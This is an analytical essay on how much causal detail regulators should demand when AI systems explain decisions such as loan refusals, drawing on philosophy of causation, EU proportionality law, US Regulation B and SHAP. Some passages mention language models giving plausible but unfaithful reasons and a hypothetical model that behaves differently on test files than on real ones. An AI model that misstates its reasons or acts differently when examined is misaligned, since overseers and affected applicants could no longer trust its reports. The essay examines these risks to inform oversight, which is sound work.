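# How much causal detail regulators should demand in explanations of AI behaviour

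## What a demand for an explanation can ask for

An explanation of an AI system's output is an account of why the system produced that output and not another. Regulators in several countries now require such explanations, for example when a lender turns down an application or a public body automates a decision. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), many regulations call for transparency, but few define a "sufficient" explanation, and most do not specify how to evaluate one.

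The omission matters because one output has many causes. A true answer to "why?" can be a fact about the case, an instruction someone gave the system, a choice someone made in training it, or events inside the model. An answer's level of detail is the kind of cause it gives, from facts about the case down to single neurons, the small computing units that make up a neural network. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guide, compares the situation to asking how someone fell ill. "I was run down and caught a virus at a party" is correct. An account of genes, immune cells and viruses would also be correct, but nobody could trace it in full, and a doctor can treat the patient without it. The firm concludes that most decisions made with generative AI need no more explaining than human decisions do. The comparison works for a patient but less well for someone developing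 a vaccine, who needs the more detailed answer.

### The chain behind one output

In an invented case, a lender uses a language model to screen loan applications. One applicant spends 47% of her monthly income on debt payments, and the model recommends refusal. It would have recommended approval if her debt ratio had been 40% or less and everything else in the application had been the same. The 40% figure is an effective limit, meaning that nobody wrote it down but the model's recommendations change from approval to refusal above it.

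The chain that ends in her refusal begins with a developer, who gathers a very large body of text and trains a general-purpose model on it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A software vendor then fine-tunes the model by training it further on 20,000 of the lender's old loan files and the decisions that loan officers reached on them. This produces a new set of weights, which changes how the model behaves. The lender adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every application and includes the sentence "Take a cautious view of existing debt." The weights turn her application into internal activity, which consists of many layers of intermediate values, and then into an output, the word "refuse". A loan officer reads the recommendation and confirms it.

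Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe a similar chain for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks through tools such as browsers. They separate system factors, which stay the same from use to use (training data, learning methods, the system prompt, the surrounding software), from contextual factors such as the task and the information available. They place "cognitive errors" closest to the harm, using the term for visible flaws in how the agent handled its task, without implying a human-like mind.

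No single party holds the records for the whole chain. In the lender's case, the developer has the original training data, the vendor has the fine-tuning files and settings, and the lender has the system prompt, the applications and the officer's notes. The model's internal activity is lost unless whoever runs the model saves it or can run the same version again on the same input. The records also vary in detail. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts model cards, which summarise a model at release, with technical logs, which list the datasets, code versions and settings of each training run.

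Firms in an AI supply chain see little of one another's work. Cobbe and colleagues called this limit the "accountability horizon", and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term for a firm's poor view of anything beyond its contractual partners. The limit affects even system prompts. *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions and see only those. The lender may therefore not know that the vendor's instructions precede its own sentence about debt. Commercial confidentiality is probably part of the reason, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds a harder problem, which is that some risks arise only when separately built parts interact, so no supplier had the knowledge to pass on. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists further obstacles, including trade secrets, fear of liability and data licences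 that forbid disclosure. It proposes signed, machine-checkable statements about what went into a component, which would keep the proprietary details private. Such a statement could confirm which years of loan files the vendor used, but not what the model learned from them.

Passing explanations down the chain adds its own error. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one firm's model feeds the next, as when a separate service reads bank statements and sends the lender a debt figure. The last firm cannot probe its suppliers' models as it can its own, so it must rely on their explanations. In the paper, an explanation is a set of estimates of how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Each firm makes these estimates for its own model, and the last firm combines them by multiplication, using the chain rule of calculus. Every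 estimate has some error. With *d* models in a row, the bound on the final squared error is the first supplier's error multiplied by *C* to the power *d* − 1, plus a further term, where *C* depends on how noisy the estimates are and how strongly the models respond to their inputs.

Hopkins and colleagues then simulated such chains with small neural networks. In longer chains, the combined explanation differed more from the one that full access would have given, and a person who followed it consistently had to change more to reverse the decision. The networks and data were artificial, so the size of the error in real lending is unknown. Still, a lender that reports its suppliers' explanations in good faith could mislead applicants about what to change.

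### One refusal, several true answers

Each row below gives a true answer to the applicant's question, "Why did you refuse me?", and a change that would have led to approval.

| What the answer names | A true answer | A change that would have led to approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the case | Your debt ratio was 47%. | A ratio of 40% or less |
| Human decision | The loan officer accepted the model's recommendation. | The officer overrides it |
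| System prompt | The lender told the model to take a cautious view of existing debt. | The lender deletes that sentence |
| Fine-tuning choice | The vendor trained the model to match past officers' decisions. | The vendor trains it to predict repayment |
| Training data | In 3,000 of the old files, from a recession, officers had refused nearly everyone above 40%. | The vendor leaves those files out |
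| Internal feature | A pattern of activity that stands for an overstretched borrower pushed the output towards "refuse". | An engineer suppresses the pattern during the run |
| Neurons | Four hundred particular neurons took unusually high values. | An engineer resets them to their averages |

The answers can all be true, because the refusal depended on all of these conditions at once. They differ in who can act on them. The applicant can pay off a loan but cannot edit a system prompt. The lender can quickly delete a sentence from the prompt but would have to pay the vendor to retrain the model. Philosophers of causation and lawyers each have their own test for choosing among true answers, and both call it proportionality.

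The answers also need different evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying models, points out that behavioural tests establish what a model does, and that methods which score the inputs identify which of them mattered. Neither shows how the model computed the result. To find that out, researchers have to examine and alter the model's internal activity, which takes far more computing and research time and often yields an incomplete account.

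### True reasons and plausible ones

The right-hand column of the table lists interventions, which change one thing while holding others fixed to see whether the outcome changes. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, carried out thousands of them on real US mortgage applications. They gave each application twice to four small open language models. The applicant's income, loan amount, debt ratio and other details stayed the same. Only the neighbourhood's share of minority residents and its relative income changed, and they matched relative income closely between the two versions. Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap, 20.6 percentage points, was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York.

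A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the outcome to differ. For example, a lender might say that its model would have recommended approval if the applicant's debt ratio had been 40% or less. An intervention can confirm or refute this claim. Anyone with access to the lender's system can enter the same application with a ratio of 40% and see whether the model recommends approval.

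A faithful explanation names what actually produced the output, whereas a merely plausible one only convinces its reader. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) takes this distinction from work by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020. Suppose the loan officer asks the model for its reason and it writes "short employment history", which the officer finds convincing. If a longer employment history would leave the refusal in place, but a lower debt ratio would reverse it, the written reason was plausible but unfaithful. Barez and colleagues warn that language models readily produce such reasons because their training rewards fluent and helpful text without guaranteeing that the text matches the computation. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) argues that in credit, this fluency makes an ungrounded reason more persuasive than the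 correct one.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. Under the approach in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), an explanation would earn credit in proportion to the number of correct predictions it yields about the model's behaviour under changed conditions. For example, "a debt ratio above 40%" predicts more about the lender's model than "high debt" does.

An explanation can cover one output or a general tendency. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, calls these local and global explanations. For example, "Your debt ratio was 47%" is a local explanation, while "For applicants with a record like yours, recommendations turn to refusal at about 40%" is a global one. The guidance gives priority to local explanations because affected people need them, but it treats global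 explanations as often critical to getting the local ones right.

The mortgage experiment shows why neither can replace the other. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the minority-neighbourhood version, even in the case of the one model whose refusal rates barely differed. No applicant could have found that pattern in a single letter. A gap of 20.6 points, in turn, means that the neighbourhood figures changed the outcome for some applicants, but only the paired test on a particular application can show whether that applicant was one of them.

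### Four people who ask

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four responses to a harm: halting it, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. An explanation that helps with one may be useless for another, so the right explanation depends on who is asking for it.

**The affected person** wants to contest the decision or change something and apply again. The applicant needs the 47% figure so she can check it, because the lender may have counted a car loan she has already paid off. She also needs to know what change would be enough for approval. An accurate account of what drove the decision can still fail to help her challenge the refusal or get an error corrected, a gap that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits Edwards and Veale with identifying.

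A true reason can fail her in this way. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for US public housing but has assets above the limit and owns a home, either of which bars admission. A language model gave only the assets as the reason for the refusal. The family could reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again because of the home. Arunkumar V tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules for access to computer systems and public benefits, and measured how well the correctness of a stated reason predicted whether acting on the explanation could work. The score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.93 for the smaller open models when only one reason applied, and 0.49 across all 20 models when several did. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped every open model that had room to improve.

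The same problem arises in lending. If the applicant's debt ratio and her missed payments were each enough for refusal, lowering the ratio alone would not change the decision, so a test that changes one fact at a time would miss the ratio's role.

**The human overseer**, here the loan officer, has to decide whether to rely on this output. According to *TRACE* (2026), Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the party using a system to interpret its outputs, and Article 14 requires human oversight, including the ability to override them. The officer has a few minutes per file and would get no help from a list of neurons. It would help to know that the debt ratio was the main reason for the recommendation, and more to know that the model does badly with, say, irregular incomes from self-employment.

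**The authority assessing a system** judges whether it complies with the law, and cares more about how the lender's model affects all applicants than about any one of them. The authority also wants to know whether the stated reason for a decision is the real one. Sources differ on how much detail this takes. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian rules, assigns technical explanations to reviewers, plain language to affected people and summaries to oversight bodies. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) holds that people with forensic and compliance duties demand the true reason, or an understanding of how the system will behave in general, and are invested enough to work through difficult material. The second view is closer to what the authority needs. A summary may be enough for routine supervision, but an authority that suspects a false reason has to be able to test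 it, which requires access to the system or to someone else's test results.

**The incident investigator** has to prevent a repeat. Suppose the lender discovers that its model has refused several hundred people whom its credit committee meant to accept. The explanation "their debt ratios were above 40%" is true of all of them but only restates the problem. The investigator needs to find the step in the causal chain that someone should change.

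How hard that is depends on the link. When xAI's chatbot Grok began raising an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company traced the behaviour to a change in the system prompt. A month earlier, an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. Its best hypothesis was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had combined to cause the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues, who discuss both cases, recommend that developers and deployers (the firms that put a system to use) keep full logs of inputs and outputs and a record of what changed in each version. For severe incidents, they also recommend giving investigators access to the same version of the model in the same computing environment, so that they can reproduce the failure.

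## Two meanings of proportionality and how each picks a level of detail

Philosophers call a cause proportionate when its description has enough detail to account for the effect and no more. Lawyers call a demand proportionate when it is suitable for its aim, necessary for it and not excessive. The philosophical test compares true explanations by how well they fit the outcome, regardless of how hard they are to produce. The legal test requires an authority to weigh what it would gain from an explanation against the burden of producing it. The two tests can therefore favour different explanations for the same applicant.

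### Yablo's pigeon

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced the idea in his 1992 article "Mental Causation". In his example, a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. The target is both red and scarlet, but Yablo argued that its redness is the better candidate for the cause, because Sophie would have pecked at a crimson target too. "The target was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue one.

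Yablo was mainly concerned with the mind. If brain activity is enough to move an arm, the decision to move it seems to have no causal role. In that case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* points out, it would make little sense to hold people responsible for what their bodies do. Yablo answered that mental states relate to brain activity much as red relates to scarlet. Someone in pain who winces would still have winced if the same pain had involved slightly different brain activity, so the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the specific brain activity.

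Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, makes this precise with a relation called screening off. X screens off Y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had X occurred without Y. The target's being red screens off its being scarlet, because Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Rubenstein (2024), in *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*, a survey of the debate, sets out two conditions that rest on this relation:

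- A cause is *enough* for an effect if it screens off every more specific version of itself.
- A cause is *required* for an effect if no more general version of it screens it off.

A proportionate cause meets both.

### Four descriptions of one refusal

The lender's case has the same structure as an example from the philosopher of science James Woodward, in which a platform collapses under 1,600 kg but would have collapsed under any weight over 1,000 kg. The table tests four descriptions of what led the lender to refuse the applicant. Her file also shows a recent change of job, which counts against her but would not have led to refusal on its own.

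| Stated cause | Test | Model's recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A debt ratio of 47% | Change the ratio to 44% | Refuse | Too specific: the refusal did not require 47% |
| A debt ratio above 40% | Change the ratio to 44%, then to 38% | Refuse, then approve | Enough and required |
| Something in the file was unfavourable | Change the ratio to 38% and keep the job change | Approve | Too general: not enough for refusal |
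| A certain neuron was active | Reset that neuron and leave the rest alone | Refuse | Made no difference by itself |

The neuron fails because the activity behind the refusal is spread over about four hundred neurons, and the others are enough without it. An engineer might still find one neuron that reverses the recommendation when it is reset. That neuron would be a cause, but probably too specific, like scarlet. If other neurons could have carried the same pattern, it is better to cite the pattern itself, which is the internal feature that represents an overstretched borrower.

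Screening off does not rank the internal feature against the debt ratio. It compares a cause with more and less specific versions of itself, and the debt ratio is an earlier link in the same chain, not a general version of the model's internal activity. Yablo shows why the test fails across links. Every cause works through some intermediate event. The cause would not have been enough without that event, and would not have been required with the event in place, so by this standard nothing could cause anything later than itself. Bertrand Russell used a similar argument to attack the whole notion of cause, but Yablo takes it as proof that the standard is absurd. An engineer who switched on the "overstretched borrower" pattern by hand might get a refusal at any debt ratio, but the applicant's debts would still have caused her refusal.

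*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) draws a related distinction between describing one cause more or less finely and opening a black box to show the mechanism inside. On Woodward's approach, an account of the mechanism always answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, it could show how the lender's model would respond if one of its circuits (connected parts that carry out a particular behaviour) worked differently. The philosophical test therefore gives regulators no general reason to leave a model's internals out of an explanation. It helps them decide how finely to describe a cause, such as whether to cite an internal feature or its neurons, or "above 40%" or "47%".

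### Interventions, stability and specificity

Woodward rebuilt the test on an interventionist account of causation, in which X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y in at least some circumstances. In a 2010 paper, he added that a proportionate explanation conveys accurate information about when the outcome would have been different, and nothing else.

A causal relation is more stable the more other conditions can change without ending it. The relation between a ratio above 40% and refusal is not very stable. If the lender deletes "Take a cautious view of existing debt" from the system prompt, the model will recommend approval for the applicant whose ratio is 47%, and the next version of the model may have a different limit. An explanation that cites the limit therefore also needs to record the model version and the system prompt.

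A cause is more specific the more finely changing it controls the effect. Each position of a radio's tuning dial brings in a different station, whereas the power switch only turns the sound on or off. The electricity supply to the lender's servers is a cause of every refusal, because without it there would be no output, but like the power switch it only controls whether there is any output. The debt ratio would be more like the dial if the model set interest rates, because each change in the ratio could then change the rate.

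### Incomplete or false

On a strict reading of the test, "her debt ratio of 47% caused the refusal" is false. Sober and Shapiro, in *Against proportionality* (2012), object with a mathematical example. Suppose that Y depends on X, and that Y equals 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. If X is in fact 3, that value was not required, because 22 would also have made Y equal 6. Yet it seems wrong to deny that X being 3 caused Y to be 6.

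McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, extends the objection to everyday causal claims. People say that hemlock killed Socrates, although another poison would have killed him too, and that a dog's bark woke the baby, although a slammed door would also have done so. If causes had to be proportionate, both statements would be false, along with many other everyday causal claims. Yablo's own position is unclear. Rubenstein quotes him denying in 1992 that proportionality is a necessary condition of causation, but *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* uses the stricter wording "c causes e only if".

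Woodward accepts the objection. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) reformulates the test so that each value of the cause no longer needs an outcome of its own. In *Proportionality* (Woodward, 2021), he separates two faults, falsity and omission. Falsity is asserting a dependence that does not exist. For example, "something in the file was unfavourable" does this if it implies that any mark against the applicant would have led to refusal. Omission is leaving out a dependence that does exist, as "47%" leaves out what would have happened at 44%. Omission comes in degrees and does not make a claim untrue. McDonnell reaches a similar view, that proportionality usually, but not always, makes an explanation better. A rule against false reasons would therefore not prohibit a letter that gives only the 47% figure. A regulator would need a separate rule about what the letter must include.

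In McDonnell's harder case, Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown one if she had not. Her throw fails the test even though it broke the window, because the window would have broken anyway. Lending software can contain a similar backup. Suppose a fixed rule refuses anyone above 45% whom the model approves. If the model recommends refusing such an applicant, reversing its recommendation would not change the outcome, and a careless tester might conclude that the model had no influence. Woodward's remedy is to keep Billy from throwing while asking what difference Suzy made. The tester would likewise have to switch off the fixed rule before changing anything else.

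### Which alternatives to compare

Franklin-Hall objects that the result depends on which alternatives someone chooses to compare. If the only colours compared are scarlet and cyan, a shade that Sophie ignores, each goes with its own outcome, so "scarlet rather than cyan" satisfies Woodward's 2010 condition as well as "red rather than not red" does. A lender's letter could likewise compare a ratio of 47% with one of 20%, and so be accurate while concealing the limit.

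Franklin-Hall shows that it goes too far to fix this by requiring an explanation to cover every way the outcome could have come about. Sophie might also peck if someone offered her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain with a current. The best explanation of her peck would then be that she saw red or one of these other things happened. The lending equivalent is a letter that gives the reason for refusal as "your debts, payment history, income or length of employment", which is true of nearly everyone the lender refuses but helps none of them. Requiring stability as well does not help, because the stated cause can include all the background conditions, and the relation then holds whatever else changes.

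Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, replies that the purpose of an explanation is to identify changes that would have altered the outcome. "Red" picks out something to change, whereas the long list doesn't show which of its items mattered. Woodward replies with rules for choosing variables. Factors that can be changed independently and act by distinct pathways should stay separate, so a lender could not merge debts with length of employment. Rubenstein, in *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, finds gaps in both replies. Woodward's rules need a precise account of what counts as a single intervention or pathway, and Blanchard's standard could make many ordinary causes look like lists.

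The gap causes fairly little trouble in credit decisions, because application forms already divide the facts into separate fields. A neural network's internal activity is not divided in advance, so researchers must decide what counts as one feature before they can test whether it made a difference. Another team could divide the same activity differently.

### What extra detail is worth

A language model may give different recommendations when it processes the same file twice, so crossing its limit may change only the probability of a refusal. For such cases, Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed measuring the average amount of information that interventions on a cause carry about its effect. Suppose that the lender's model refuses 10% of the time at or below the limit and 90% of the time above it, and that a tester tries both ranges equally often. The description "above or not above 40%"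 then carries 0.53 bits of information about the outcome. If the upper range is split into two equally common parts, with a refusal rate of 85% in the lower part and 95% in the higher, the three-way description carries 0.54 bits. A finer description never scores lower on this measure than a coarser one.

Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, doubt that people should always want the extra information. One brand of cigarettes may be slightly more dangerous than the rest, but someone who wants to avoid lung cancer will avoid every brand. They describe a test from Kinney's earlier work, which measures how much a person would pay to learn the finer detail before acting. The applicant will aim for 40% either way, so the extra hundredth of a bit has no value to her. It might have some value to an authority that has to estimate how many people a fault affected.

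Woodward answers that proportionality is an ideal that holds other things being equal, and he resists making it depend on individual interests. That may be right for science, but Kinney and Lombrozo have the stronger case in regulation, because an applicant, a loan officer and an investigator use an explanation for different purposes.

### The contrast a regulator has to state

Most requests for a cause contain an unspoken "rather than". Menzies argues in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* that Yablo's observations point towards a contrastive view of causation, on which one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another.

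In the lender's case, the contrast in the question determines which cause in the chain the answer should give. If the question is why the model recommended refusal rather than approval, the answer is that the applicant's debt ratio was above 40%. If it is why the limit is 40% rather than 45%, the answer may lie in the 3,000 recession files in the fine-tuning data. If it is why the model refused an application in June that it would have approved in May, the answer may be that the lender added its sentence about debt in between. The pigeon test can settle how finely to describe the cause, but only after someone has specified the question.

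A rule that tells a lender to "explain the decision" lets the lender choose which alternative to compare the decision with, and the lender has an incentive to choose the least awkward one. The regulator can prevent this by specifying both the outcome to be explained and the alternative, for example "why the system refused this person rather than approving her" or "why refusals rose under this version compared with the last".

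### Proportionality in EU law

*Proportionality: Challenging the Critics* (Möller, 2012) describes legal proportionality as the most important doctrinal tool in constitutional rights law worldwide for decades. In the EU, the principle is set out in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which the content and form of EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". That article binds the EU's own institutions, but proportionality is also a general principle of EU law, so national authorities must respect it when they apply EU rules.

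The Court of Justice set out the steps in its 1990 Fedesa judgment, which upheld a ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. A measure must be suitable, meaning it can contribute to a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary, meaning the authority must choose the least burdensome of the suitable measures available. Its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim, a step lawyers call balancing. The court gives lawmakers wide discretion over policy and usually strikes down only what is manifestly inappropriate, so a lender would probably do better to challenge a particular demand than the law behind it.

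Balancing is the most disputed step. Sartor, in *The Logic of Proportionality*, analyses it as reasoning about quantities even when nobody assigns numbers. Critics call balancing impressionistic, though Möller concludes that they have not made their case. Assessing the two demands below depends heavily on the necessity step, which is easier to check.

An authority suspects that the 40% limit comes from decisions loan officers made during a recession, and demands all the training data. This demand is suitable for the vendor's loan files, which could show how officers decided in those years, but not for the developer's general text, which is very unlikely to reveal anything about this lender's past decisions.

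The files are necessary only if nothing less intrusive would serve the aim equally well. A count of approvals and refusals by year and debt ratio might show the same pattern without exposing anyone's finances, in which case the demand for the files would fail. The count would not be an adequate substitute if the authority had good reason to distrust it. Even then, inspecting the files at the vendor's office would be less intrusive than taking copies. In the balancing step, the authority would weigh the privacy of thousands of past applicants and the vendor's commercial interests against the harm it suspects. One complaint might not justify the intrusion, but several hundred doubtful refusals probably would.

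Also, the files could show that the pattern existed, but not that it produced the limit. To establish that, the vendor would have to retrain the model without the recession files and compare the results. This is a heavier demand, and it would have to pass the same three steps.

To check that debt was the real reason for the refusal, the authority demands the internal features behind the output. The demand is suitable only if the available methods can reliably find those features in this model. Even then, it is unnecessary for this aim, because rerunning the application with a ratio of 38% would test the stated reason with almost no effort. The EU AI Act applies similar reasoning to source code, which authorities can obtain only as a last resort.

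The result changes if the authority has evidence that the model handles test files differently from real ones. Rerunning applications would then not be an adequate substitute, and examining the model's internals might be necessary. The authority would still have to consider the burden, which could include weeks of specialist work and access to weights that the lender does not hold. Trade secrets would not automatically rule out the examination, because the Court of Justice's Dun & Bradstreet judgment calls for an authority or court to weigh them against the applicant's rights.

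### Where the two tests disagree

The 47% figure is the simplest case in which the two tests give different results. Under Yablo's test it is surplus detail, because 44% would have led to the same refusal, so a regulator that relied on this test alone would leave it out. A duty to disclose it would easily pass the legal test. The duty is meant to let the applicant catch mistakes such as the paid-off car loan, and the exact ratio is the one number she can check. "Above 40%" would not serve that aim, and printing the exact ratio takes almost no effort.

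The tests can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the limit is 40% for salaried applicants and 34% for self-employed ones, with further adjustments for income and region. By Woodward's standard, a full schedule of limits is the better explanation because it omits the fewest dependencies. But producing it might take thousands of test runs and reveal most of the lender's credit policy. A salaried applicant needs only the limit that applied to her, so a demand for the schedule in her complaint would probably fail on necessity. An authority investigating how the lender treats self-employed people has a different aim and may need the whole schedule.

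## Credit refusals: reasons drawn from the applicant's data

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty, and Regulation B sets out the details. The Federal Reserve wrote the regulation and administered it until 2011, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) reissued the text with no new substantive duties, so a lender that uses a language model today follows rules largely written for paper forms and simple scorecards. These rules require facts about the case, but a refusal letter does not have to mention a system prompt, the training data or anything inside the model.

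### What the letter must contain

Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires a lender to state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It is not enough to cite internal standards or tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score. Under the official interpretation, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to either send the reasons or tell the applicant that she has a right to them.

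The lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, the interpretation allows a letter to give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rules sort possible letters to the applicant with a 47% debt ratio as follows.

| Reason in the letter | Enough? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "You did not meet our lending standards" | No | Internal standards are not a specific reason |
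| "Your score was too low" | No | A missed score is not a specific reason either |
| "Recent change of job" | No | It leaves out the factor that decided the case |
| "Debt ratio" | Yes | The lender may omit the figure and the limit |
| "Debt ratio of 47%, above our limit of 40%" | Yes | This is more than the rules require |

Regulation B therefore demands less detail here than legal proportionality would allow, but it is stricter about truth.

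If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for refusal, the lender must say so in the letter, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. A lender may not replace an odd but true reason with a more convincing one.

When software and a person both assess an application, the reasons for refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she fails the scoring stage, the letter gives factors from the score. If she passes it and an officer then refuses her, the letter gives the factors that the officer reviewed. If her score is borderline and an officer refuses her after a review, the letter must give factors from both the score and the review. A loan officer who confirms a language model's recommendation doesn't fit any of these cases exactly. The borderline case is probably the closest, and a careful lender would check both what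 the officer relied on and what influenced the model's recommendation.

Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose it and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is among them. That list does not satisfy Regulation B, because those factors explain the score and the lender may have refused the application for some other reason.

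### Two ways to choose the reasons

A scorecard gives points for each factor and approves anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. Every point is visible, but the lender still has to decide which factors were the main reasons for a refusal. The official interpretation describes two methods, which date from a 1982 Federal Reserve interpretation. Each compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The near-pass comparison uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the all-applicants comparison uses the average among everyone who applied.

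Suppose that a scorecard has a pass mark of 150 and an applicant scores 120.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 10 | 78 | 18 |
| Debt | 35 | 55 | 20 | 42 | 7 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 30 | 5 | 29 | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 155 | 35 | 149 | 29 |

The main reason for the refusal is debt if the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, and payment history if it compares the applicant with everyone who applied. The people who just passed tended to have modest payment records and low debts, while the whole pool included many people with excellent payment records and heavier debts. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, and the lender may use either.

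The two comparisons answer different questions. The near-pass comparison comes closer to answering "why did you refuse me rather than approve me?", because it compares the applicant with people the lender approved. The all-applicants comparison explains why she scored below the average applicant, who in this example would also have failed, with a total of 149, one point short.

Even with the near-pass comparison, she would not know how to get approved. Raising her debt score to 55 would bring her total to 140, and she would still be refused. She would also have to raise her payment history score to 70, which would bring her total to exactly 150.

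Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Since the two comparisons can give different results, lenders have a good deal of freedom. The choice matters little on a scorecard with three factors, because the letter can list them all. When a model has several hundred factors and the letter has room for four, the choice of comparison can determine which ones the applicant learns about.

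### Shapley values and their baseline

A scorecard adds up the points for each factor, but in a machine learning model the effect of one factor can depend on another. A given debt ratio might count for more when income is irregular, for example. Lenders therefore need a way to divide the model's result among the factors. The best-known tool is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It adapts a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a jointly earned payoff among the players of a game.

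In SHAP, the players are the input factors. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, which is the person or group that the lender compares her with. Let *N* be the set of all *n* factors. For any subset *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The Shapley value of factor *i* is then

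φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset *S* that does not contain *i*. In words, start from the baseline and switch the factors to the applicant's values one at a time. Note how much the output changes when factor *i* switches, and average that change over every possible order of switching. The values of all the factors add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the baseline.

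This is easy to calculate for the scorecard. With the near-pass averages as the baseline, switching debt from 55 to 35 always lowers the score by 20 points, whatever values the other factors have. The second bracket in each term of the formula is therefore −20, and the weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value of debt is −20. Payment history gets −10 and length of history −5. With the averages of all applicants as the baseline, the values are −18 for payment history, −7 for debt and −4 for length of history.

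These are the shortfalls from the table, and they reverse in the same way. For a purely additive score, SHAP reproduces either of the Federal Reserve's two methods, depending on the baseline the lender chooses. An examiner who is told only "we use SHAP" therefore doesn't know whom the lender compares applicants with.

Interacting factors cause a further problem. Suppose an applicant has a high debt ratio and several missed payments, the baseline applicant has neither, and an output of 1 means refusal and 0 means approval. One model refuses anyone with either factor, and another refuses only people with both.

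| Values taken from the applicant | Model that refuses for either problem | Model that refuses only for both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Debt ratio only | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each factor | ½ | ½ |
| What she must fix | Both | Either one |

The Shapley values are the same for both models, but the applicant needs opposite advice. SHAP does at least detect both factors in the first model, whereas a test that changes one fact at a time would miss them. But it only divides responsibility for a refusal among the factors. To find out what would lead to approval, the lender has to run the model on a changed application.

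Mixing one person's values with another's can also create applicants who could not exist, such as one whose debt payments exceed her income but whose debt ratio is low. The model's training data contains no such cases, so its output for them may mean little. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by averaging only over realistic combinations, but they can then attribute part of the score to a factor the model never uses, because that factor tends to accompany one it does use. This is a problem under Regulation B, which restricts the reasons for a scored refusal to factors that the system actually scored. A dishonest lender can also build a model designed to make SHAP's explanations misleading.

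### Models with a thousand inputs

A model with a thousand inputs has about 10³⁰¹ subsets of factors, far too many to test. Software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets or, for some kinds of model, such as those built from decision trees, uses a shortcut to calculate them exactly.

The four reasons a lender picks from a thousand inputs also depend on how it groups them. Suppose 20 of the inputs measure debt in slightly different ways and each has a Shapley value of −2, while a single input for missed payments has −10. A ranking of separate inputs puts missed payments first. If the lender adds the debt measures together, debt comes first with −40. The same overlap can make a direct test misleading, because lowering the debt ratio alone leaves 19 other measures that still show heavy debt. A sound test would recalculate the whole file as if the applicant had paid off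 part of her debt.

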